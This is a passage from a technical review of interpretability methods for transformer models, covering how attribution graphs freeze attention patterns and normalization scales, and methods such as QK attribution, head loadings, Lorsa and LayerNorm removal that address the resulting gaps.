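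"National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. The suggestion that it acts mainly through attention is plausible, because the model has to work out that "National" is accounted for and that the next letter comes from "Digital". But a word that played no part at all would look the same in a frozen graph. The steering experiments on this prompt also held attention fixed, so they couldn't distinguish between the two possibilities. For the Sally and World War II prompts, we know what a good explanation would have to include and can see that it is missing, but we can't tell from the acronym graph whether anything is missing.

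### Is half an explanation enough?

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing as a standard way to divide the problem in two. The first step is to explain what the model does given its attention patterns, and the second is to explain why it attends where it does. For the second step, they propose studying QK circuits, as Elhage and colleagues did in small models.

The defense is reasonable as a research plan, because the scores and the copied content do come from separate matrices. How much the first half explains by itself depends on the prompt. For "DAG", it includes how the model assembles letters into a token, which is a substantial part of the computation. For the World War II question, it explains only that the letter B was copied from option B. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) traces circuits through transcoder features without modeling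 attention patterns, and acknowledges that its circuits are necessarily incomplete as a result. It gives coreference resolution, working out what a word such as "she" refers to, as another task where the second half is critical.

The product term in the three-part split belongs to neither half, because it arises only when content and pattern change together. In the toy head, this term was 1.14, half the size of the total effect. A researcher who explains the content and the pattern separately still has to work out how they interact.

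### Which head carried the information?

Even where the attention patterns need no explanation, you can't tell from an edge which heads contributed to it. Its weight is a sum over all heads and chains of heads, so one head might account for the whole edge from "Digital" to the "say D" features, or dozens might share it. Two heads that contribute +5 and −4 give the same edge weight as a single head that contributes +1. An edge between two features at the same position can also pass partly through attention, because heads can attend to the position they write to.

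Sometimes a researcher mainly needs to know which heads carry an edge. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" fed into later features that represent whether the statement is plausible. The input features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The clear difference was that different sets of heads carried the edges in the two cases, which an edge summed over heads doesn't show.

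In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured how widely edges are spread over heads in GPT-2. To find a head's share of an edge, they recomputed the edge with the gradient blocked at that head and took the difference. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" have edges to the logit of "small". It took more than forty of the model's 144 heads to account for 80% of the attribution on those edges.

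For comparison, Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss almost unchanged. Five heads were enough in the retrained model. Over ten graphs, the original model needed on average 3.4 times as many heads as the retrained one to reach 90% of an edge's attribution. But retraining changed the model, so its five heads may not be the most important of the original forty. The shares also overlap, because a chain of two heads counts in full towards the share of each.

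This loss is easier to reverse than the loss of the causes behind attention. The local replacement model still contains all the heads and their recorded weights, so a researcher can block the heads one at a time, as Draye and colleagues did. This took several hours per graph for the original GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and several minutes for the sparse version. Separating an edge into individual paths is much harder. Kamath and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, and that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this. Blocking heads can't reveal why a head attended to "Sally", because the local replacement model contains the attention weights only as constants.

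### The same omission in image models

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to images and keeps attention patterns frozen. It analyzes the part of the image generator FLUX.1 in which text and image have separate weights and interact only through attention, so every edge from a word to a region of the image runs through a frozen pattern. For the prompt "a white stop sign", which tends to produce a red one, the graph shows that features on the words "stop sign" raise a "red" image feature and features for "white" lower it. The strength of each effect depends partly on how much the image region attends to those words, which the graph does not explain. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that its graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

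Freezing also cuts more causal paths in FLUX.1 than in a language model, because information in FLUX.1 flows from later tokens to earlier ones as well as forward. A feature at any position can therefore influence the attention patterns at all the others.

The same is true among the image tokens of Gemma 3, the model that Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales. Their limitations section covers hard-to-read attention maps, near-duplicate features, computing requirements and human labor, and it mentions bidirectional attention between image tokens as a possible complication. It doesn't mention that the graphs leave the attention patterns unexplained.

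*DifFRACT* cites circuit tracing in language models as precedent for keeping attention frozen, and freezing also makes its contributions add up exactly. Explaining the attention patterns as well would take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the number of terms grows quadratically, because each attention score must be attributed to pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it reads from. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, with about 235 active features per token, a single score for a single head could involve some 55,000 pairs.

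## How can the causes behind attention be put back into the graph?

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues proposed a two-part method for explaining the attention weights that attribution graphs hold fixed. QK attribution splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that reads and one at the position it reads from. Head loadings measure how much each head contributed to an edge of the graph, which helps researchers decide which scores are worth explaining.

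### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is a product of what the head reads at two positions, so if both residual streams are sums, it multiplies out like $(a+b)(c+d)$. Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. They then write the vector at the query position $q$, which does the reading, and the vector at the key position $k$, which the head may read from, as sums of features:

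$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + e_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the feature activations at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors, and $b$ is the autoencoder's bias. The errors $e_q$ and $e_k$ hold whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the score becomes

$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\; v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b,\ e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

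The terms add up exactly to the score. A researcher sorts them by size and reads the labels of the top pairs. Adding up all the terms that contain one feature gives that feature's total contribution to the score.

Terms that involve the bias can be informative too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some heads have a term that combines the query-side bias with key-side features for names. The bias is the same on every prompt, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

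In the original toy head, where a query feature of strength 1 met a key feature of strength 2, frozen attribution gave both features zero. QK attribution assigns the whole score of 2 to the pair without dividing it, which is reasonable because neither feature produces any score alone. But this 2 is measured in attention score, while the graph's edges are measured in preactivation or logit. Removing either feature lowers the logit by 1.14, a drop that also depends on the softmax and the values at both positions.

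Ge and colleagues had already split attention scores among autoencoder features in 2024. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find the heads to apply this decomposition to.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Every layer that an edge spans multiplies the number of possible chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by drawing edges only between adjacent layers, which they can do because they have a dictionary for the residual stream at every layer. Each path then passes through at most one head before it reaches another feature, and a chain of heads appears in the graph as a chain of edges with features in between.

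The part of an edge that runs through attention is a sum over the heads of a single layer:

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

The source feature $s$ is at position $p_s$, the target $t$ is at position $p_t$, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from $p_t$ to $p_s$. Each term is the loading of one head, so a researcher can now list each head's share of an edge directly, even when several heads in a layer share it.

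This formula still uses the recorded attention weight, so the edges treat attention as frozen. QK attribution supplements them by letting a researcher look up the heads with the largest loadings for an edge between two positions, and then the feature pairs that produced those heads' scores. A feature that affects the output only by directing attention still has no path to the logit, but it now appears among these feature pairs.

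The drawback of using autoencoders on the residual stream is that, unlike transcoders, they don't replace the MLPs, so the attribution has to pass through the model's own nonlinear neurons. Kamath and colleagues use gradients for this, which are accurate only for tiny changes. They acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or valid only very close to the original input.

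They tried two other designs that avoid long chains of heads. One starts with a graph of transcoders and adds autoencoders on the attention outputs. The other replaces the attention layers with a kind of transcoder that moves information between positions. In both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### Aunts, rhymes and opposites

The frozen graph for the Aunt Sally prompt showed only that the model copied the name. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally". These heads' scores come partly from features for names in general and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles.

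To test this, they chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads compute their scores, leaving the content available for copying unchanged. With the features removed, Haiku no longer repeated "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. A graph with frozen attention cannot predict this result. They suspect they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

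Many edges run from "Aunt" features at the first "Aunt" to "last token was Aunt" features at "Sally", and nearly all the strong ones go through the same heads. Those heads' attention scores come mainly from query-side features for first names and key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. In a text with several titled names, the heads should attend to the nearest title, which requires information about position.

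Several matches often contribute to one attention score. For example, when the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Independently, query-side features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with key-side features of the same kind. The cross terms between these two matches are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a drastic simplification, since they see several other kinds of pair.

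*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining single heads and applies it to an induction head that matches rhymes. In a text where "gleam" follows a line ending in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. The top feature pair has a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit does exactly what it does in ordinary induction, so a frozen graph, which contains only the OV half, would look much the same whether the head had matched a rhyme or a repeated word.

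For the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku completes with "grand", the frozen graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features. Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues had guessed that special heads invert the meaning but could not confirm it. Head loadings show that a limited set of heads carries these edges, and QK attribution links their scores to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to give near-synonyms of "small" such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. This explains when the heads become active, but QK attribution doesn't address how their OV circuits turn "small" into "large".

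### Multiple choice and bananas

In the question about the end of World War II, the frozen graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but not to the date. The heads that carry those edges attend to "correct answer" features. Part of their attention score comes from the query-side bias, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The score is higher when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

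Kamath and colleagues tested this by moving the "correct answer" feature on the key side only. They suppressed it on the tokens of option B, alone or while adding it to the tokens of option A or C. They report that the model's answers confirmed the mechanism. In the graph, the feature appears to come from a combination of features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The researchers could not trace this further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

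The clearest case for QK attribution is the banana question, in which different heads carried the edges from "banana" depending on the stated color. Kamath and colleagues call the heads from the yellow version, which Haiku answers with "Yes", concordance heads, and those from the red version, which it answers with "No", discordance heads. The scores of both depend on pairs of a color feature on the query side and a banana feature on the key side:

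| Feature pair | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

The QK circuit compares the stated color with the fruit. The OV circuits then write either "plausible properties" or "discordant statements" at the position of the color. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated color.

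In the yellow version, they strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either type also flipped the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one mismatch is enough to reject it.

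The same heads respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 pairs with a "5" feature on the second number, which raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads. If the second number is 6, these effects reverse. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also provide some support that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. They skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, which roughly means that similar content at the two positions tends to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores.

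These interventions are better evidence than a plausible list of feature pairs because they change the scores and show how the model responds. But each covers only one prompt or a few closely related ones, and Kamath and colleagues present them as first attempts.

### From a score to an attention pattern

QK attribution explains attention scores, but the output depends on attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from all the scores together. For example, if a position with a score of 2 competes with one other position, its weight is 0.88 when the other score is 0, 0.50 when it is 2, and 0.05 when it is 5. QK attribution gives the same list of pairs for the score of 2 in all three cases.

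The largest terms in such a list can also be irrelevant, since a pair that adds 10 to every score has no effect on the attention pattern. A pair that adds only 1 to a single position's score can still change where the head attends. The terms that explain why a head attended to "Sally" are therefore the ones that differ between "Sally" and the other positions.

The method computes the scores at all positions, including negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases of suppression and have to look for them by hand. The problem remained in May 2026, when Luger and colleagues noted that a head could attend to A when A is present, and otherwise to B, just by giving A a higher score. Their analysis considers one pair of positions at a time, so it cannot detect such a rule.

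Three sources of error enter before the softmax:

- Many models normalize the residual stream before computing queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues linearize this step, so the contributions still depend on a fixed normalization scale.
- The positional information from rotary embeddings affects the score but belongs to no feature.
- Autoencoder errors at one position multiply with every feature at the other. If the errors are large, much of the score belongs to pairs with no interpretation.

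### What one prompt reveals about a head

A correct list of pairs for one prompt may not show much about how the head behaves on others. For example, Luger and colleagues studied a head in an early layer of Haiku. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and this head attends from the second part to the first. QK attribution finds a key-side feature for the token "1" and a query-side feature for the particular three-digit ending, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit.

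Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it is most active contain such questions, so the name "correct answer head" would describe only what it did for one prompt. On other texts, such as sentiment classification or dialogue between two speakers, it matches content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to repeat such content. The features differ completely from case to case, but the head's key weights map many of them close together. They think this is probably one general behavior, but they aren't sure.

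Another of their examples shows that explaining one head's attention may require tracing what an earlier head did. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query-side feature for the Ivory Coast paired with a key-side feature for Zambia. The Zambia feature is active at "a" because an earlier head copied it there from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A mismatch of countries therefore matters, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.27 suggests that something more specific to the Ivory Coast also contributes.

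### Replacing the attention layer

QK attribution explains the model's own heads one by one, which is a problem if the meaningful units are not heads. The head that handles years also joins the parts of long words and attends between line breaks. Conversely, several heads might share one behavior, a possibility called attention superposition.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for such sharing with multi-token transcoders, which move information between positions. Each feature activates at a source position and travels to other positions according to its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and a decoder writes it out. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence for attention superposition, but Luger and colleagues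 later wrote that they had no confirmed example of it in a real language model.

A multi-token transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model and keeps them frozen, so it can describe which information moves together but can't explain why a head attended where it did. Autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues added these autoencoders to attribution graphs and found them less useful than they had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. This fits the view that those graphs are mainly missing the QK half of attention.

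A further proposal, QK diagonalization, was still in development. It learns query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts only with its own key feature. That would shorten the list of pairs from every combination to one per feature. It also trains on the attention pattern after the softmax, so competition between positions would affect which features it learns.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the attention patterns as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer's original heads with thousands of Lorsa heads. Only a few of these are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. In automated tests these heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, which groups of heads share, so a graph built on it doesn't have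 to copy the original attention weights.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that developed Lorsa, combines Lorsa with transcoders to build what the team calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting graphs, in which Lorsa heads are nodes alongside transcoder features. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in pairs.

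Of these methods, this one comes closest to putting attention into the graph itself, but it raises some difficulties. A Lorsa head is trained to reproduce what the layer writes, and its attention might have different causes from that of the original heads. Each Lorsa head writes along only one direction, so a behavior such as induction, which can copy almost anything, has to be split over many of them. A Lorsa head also multiplies attention weights by values, which makes its output nonlinear in any feature that affects both. Neuronpedia's description doesn't specify how the graph's edges handle this product.

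### Making attention sparser

Draye and colleagues change the model instead of the explanation. They give each pair of positions in each attention head a gate, whose probability of being open depends on the pair's score. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, which softmax alone never does. They then retrain the model to close as many gates as possible. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%.

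In the graphs analyzed, accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the retrained GPT-2 than in the original, which leaves far fewer scores to explain. A query-key pair here is one head reading from one position to another, not a pair of features. Whether a gate is open depends only on its own pair's score, so competition between positions no longer determines which positions the head reads from, though it still affects how much the head reads from each.

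The edges still come from a run with attention patterns and other nonlinear parts frozen. To explain the patterns, Draye and colleagues trace which features influenced the query and key vectors in the important query-key pairs. For the five pairs that matter most in "The opposite of 'large' is", the keys depend mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on features for bracketed tokens. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the French example from Haiku. In Haiku, however, the "opposite" features that mattered were on the query side, so the two models seem to use the same information in different ways.

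### Explaining attention without a feature dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a head's actual query and key vectors. The researcher first picks a property that might matter, such as whether an item in a list belongs to the category the prompt asks about. The method then has three steps:

1. Average the product $q k^T$ over many cases in which the key has the property, and again over cases in which it doesn't.
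2. Subtract one average from the other. Whatever doesn't depend on the property should cancel.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the difference, using a singular value decomposition. These give one small subspace for queries and another for keys.

In Llama 3.1-8B, one direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles. On 1,000 prompts, Lee and colleagues took the key vectors of an item in the right category and an item in a wrong one, and swapped their components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace. This moved attention to the wrong item far more than swapping components in a random subspace did. Not all of the attention moved, so these heads also use information that the method did not capture.

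For prompts that list which object is in which box, one method splits the attention scores into a part for the order in which the objects appear, a part for the identity of the object, and an unexplained remainder. It works on queries and keys after the model has normalized the residual stream, so it needs no frozen normalization scale. But the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and if two subspaces overlap, the shared part goes to whichever one the researcher removes first. The method also doesn't trace a property back to the earlier components that produced it.

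*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, May 2026) introduced Unpack, a method that starts from the direct logit attributions of heads and MLPs and passes their credit back to earlier components until all of it reaches the input tokens. At a head, the credit can go to whatever supplied the values, keys or queries. Unpack needs one run of the model and no trained dictionary.

Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where GPT-2 Small should answer "Alice". With the best variant, which uses all three routes, the correct name received the most credit on 97% of 100 prompts, compared with 21% for the best variant that followed only the keys. Unpack also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, each through the expected route. One of them runs from heads that suppress the repeated name to the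 queries of the heads that copy the answer, and frozen attribution would miss it.

The amounts are harder to interpret. Unpack divides each component by the fixed normalization scale of the whole residual stream, and by convention weights the value, key and query routes equally, at one third each. In the toy head, removing the value feature lowered the logit more than twice as much as removing the query or key feature, and no fixed set of weights would suit every head. Unpack does avoid one problem described above. It ranks components by how much their contributions to the score vary between positions, so a component that raises all scores equally doesn't rank higher for doing so.

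Chen and colleagues tested only this task, though on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also say Unpack describes what the model computed on an input, not what would happen if something changed.

### What the public tools support

The open-source library circuit-tracer builds the original kind of attribution graph. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 lists no attention nodes, head loadings or QK attributions. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced an update that added support for another type of transcoder and for locally stored features (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

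The same announcement introduced OpenMOSS's graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. There, anyone can generate a graph with Lorsa nodes and lists of query and key features, but only for Qwen3-1.7B. Luger and colleagues released the interface of their tool for single heads and a public demonstration that covers every head of Gemma 3 1B. Users who want QK attributions for another model have to write the server that computes them. Code for Unpack and for contrastive covariances is also public.

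Circuit-tracer supports models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but for most of the models it supports, its graphs still don't show what causes the attention patterns.

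## What goes wrong when the normalization scale is frozen?

Even a DLA value, which involves no other layer, has a frozen normalization scale in its denominator. The scale is a single number for each position and layer, but every component that writes to a position helps determine it, and it affects everything that the next layer or the unembedding reads there. Removing one component therefore changes how much all the others contribute.

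### The error in a single contribution

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $c$ the output of one component and $w$ the unembedding row of a token. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, the component's DLA is $w \cdot c / \sigma(r)$, as before, and its direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{w \cdot (r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

The direct effect takes $c$ out of the stream, recomputes the scale and compares the two logits. Since $w \cdot c$ equals $w \cdot r - w \cdot (r-c)$, subtracting one formula from the other gives

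$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) - \mathrm{DE}(c) = w \cdot (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\right)$$

The error is the dot product of $w$ with the rest of the residual stream, multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the scale. The error can be large even for a component that writes nothing along $w$.

For a small example, take a stream with two entries, $r = (3, 4)$, and use the vector's length as the scale. If $w = (1, 0)$, the logit is $3/5 = 0.6$. Suppose that three components wrote this stream:

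| Component | DLA | Logit after removal | Direct effect | Error of DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0 | 1.000 | −0.400 | 0.400 |
| (1, 0) | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| (2, 0) | 0.400 | 0.243 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| Sum | 0.600 | | 0.110 | 0.490 |

The component (0, 4) writes at right angles to $w$, so its DLA is zero, but it supplies most of the stream's length. Without it, the stream is (3, 0), of length 3, and the logit rises to 1. The component (1, 0) pushes towards the token but also lengthens the stream slightly. Removing it cuts the numerator by a third, but the scale also falls from 5 to 4.47, which offsets part of the loss. Its DLA therefore overstates the effect of removing it by almost a third.

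When the rest of the stream favors the token, DLA is too high for any component whose removal shortens the stream and too low for one whose removal lengthens it. Removing a component can lengthen the stream if that component partly cancels the others.

The error from freezing the scale can be larger than a small component's contribution. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 15 to a logit, and removing a head shrinks the scale enough to raise that contribution by 1%. The error is then 0.15. If the head's DLA is 0.1, its direct effect is −0.05, so the DLA has the wrong sign.

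The formula for an edge into a feature is the same, except that the feature's reading vector replaces $w$ and the scale before the feature's layer replaces the final scale.

### Why small components don't solve the problem

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) suggests why the error might be small when each component is small compared with the stream. Moving a vector slightly along its own direction doesn't change the normalized result, while moving it slightly at right angles changes the result as if the scale were constant. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so Nanda guesses that normalization matters little for small changes and a lot for large ones.

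But the components of a residual stream can't all be at right angles to it, because they add up to it. Shrinking every component by 1% shrinks the whole stream by 1%, which normalization undoes, so the logit stays the same. The effects of shrinking the components one at a time must therefore add up to approximately zero. In the example above, they are +0.0039, −0.0013 and −0.0026. With a frozen scale, the predicted effects add up to a 1% fall in the logit.

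No set of contributions can both add up to a nonzero logit and predict these small effects. So requiring contributions to add up to the logit causes some of the error, however finely a researcher divides the stream. Most of the error could fall on a few components that supply much of the stream's length.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error of direct logit attribution (DLA) in a real language model. They also produced versions of GPT-2 in which this error can't occur because the normalization scale is constant.

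They replaced the scale in each LayerNorm with its average over a batch of text, kept the linear parts of LayerNorm, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. Changing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they changed them one by one, with a few training steps in between. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then did the same for the inputs to queries and keys and for the inputs to values, and changed the final normalization last. In GPT-2 Small, they made all the replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run.

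A constant scale is a poor approximation if the true scale varies widely between token positions. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a penalty for this variation to the training loss. An earlier procedure without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. With the penalty, they removed LayerNorm even from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in about 26 hours of GPU time.

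As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in. The table gives the average loss per token (lower is better) on texts from The Pile, a large public collection, excluding texts with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
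| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss rose by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the original models. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the controls, so LayerNorm seems to have a small but lasting benefit.

The filtering makes a big difference for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered texts, the version without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three texts with unfamiliar tokens raised the average, with losses of up to 5 million on a single token. A model with LayerNorm can't have losses this large, because normalization fixes the length of the final vector, which limits the size of every logit.

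Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling" is a little too strong for the original models. Their experiment shows that GPT-2 can learn to do without LayerNorm after a few hundred training steps, but it may still have used LayerNorm before that training.

### How large is the error of DLA?

Baroni and colleagues computed each attention head's DLA and direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect. The result was 49% for GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% for the control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm (39% to 75%), and 0% for the model without LayerNorm.

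The zero was guaranteed, because the bracketed term in the error formula is zero when the scale is constant. The intervals of the other two models overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that fine-tuning made the error worse.

The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that DLA was off by half for each head. Baroni and colleagues chose this ratio because they found that the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the effect. For the same reason, a simple correction, such as reducing all DLA values by a third, wouldn't work.

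The measurement covers single target logits in one model of 124 million parameters. Single logits are a hard case for DLA because the error formula multiplies the change in scale by everything the rest of the stream contributes to that logit, and some of that may be irrelevant to the prediction. For example, adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding would shift all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, but it would change the measured error. The measurement also covers only whole heads, so the error for MLPs or individual features could be quite different. And an average error doesn't show how often DLA gives the wrong sign or ranks heads incorrectly.

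Still, the error was measured directly on ordinary text, and it is too large for DLA to be treated as a close estimate of direct effects on single logits in GPT-2 Small.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether LayerNorm is what makes another shortcut, attribution patching, inaccurate. Activation patching swaps activations between a clean and a corrupted run, and it requires a new run to measure how each activation changes the output. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates all the changes at once from derivatives.

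Nanda found that attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of most heads and layers but bad ones for the whole residual stream. He had expected the residual stream estimates to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, where little computation remains, and he thought LayerNorm caused the errors. If he was right, attribution patching should work much better in a model without LayerNorm.

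Baroni and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error. On a scale where positive numbers mean smaller errors than in the control model, the average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The researchers infer that other nonlinearities cause most of the error.

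This result is consistent with the large error of DLA. In a direct effect, the final normalization is the only nonlinear step between a component's output and the logits, so it causes the entire error. An estimate that runs through several layers is also affected by the nonlinearities in softmax and the MLPs, and freezing the scale doesn't help with those. If attribution graphs are similar, unfreezing only the normalization scales wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of removing a feature. The comparison is indirect, though, because attribution patching takes derivatives through the attention patterns that a graph freezes.

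### Neurons that work through the scale

One remedy Nanda considers for attribution patching is to treat the scales as constants. He calls this principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything meaningful, and "pretty broken if it does". He leaves open whether models use LayerNorm this way.

A year later, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found neurons that do (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). These entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, are in the last MLP layer. Their output weights are unusually large, which training normally discourages, but have almost no effect on which token the unembedding favors.

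This happens because the unembedding matrix gives some directions in the residual stream almost no effect on any logit. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and roughly a dozen such directions, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively in them. Their output lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The component (0, 4) does the same in the example with two entries.

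Shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes the model less confident but doesn't change which token is most likely. If the only two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Dividing both logits by 1.25 changes the probabilities to 83% and 17%.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, once with the final scale free to respond and once with it fixed. (They call the effect with the fixed scale the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for the effect with the free scale.) The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in seven models, the largest being LLaMA 2 7B.

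The models without LayerNorm provide an independent check. In the original GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues set the three strongest confidence neurons to their average activations. Output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large weights, but setting them to their averages had no effect.

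That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The neurons probably account for only part of what LayerNorm does. In GPT-2 Small, disabling three of them in the control model lowered its entropy to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

Stolfo and colleagues point out that DLA misses entropy neurons almost completely. An attribution graph would miss a feature that acts in the same way, just as it misses features whose only effect is to direct attention. The graph might show why "Sally" was the most likely next word but omit a reason the model wasn't more certain of it. This is relevant to the Aunt Sally prompt because the prompt repeats earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues repeated sequences, which limits the loss from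 confident predictions that turn out wrong.

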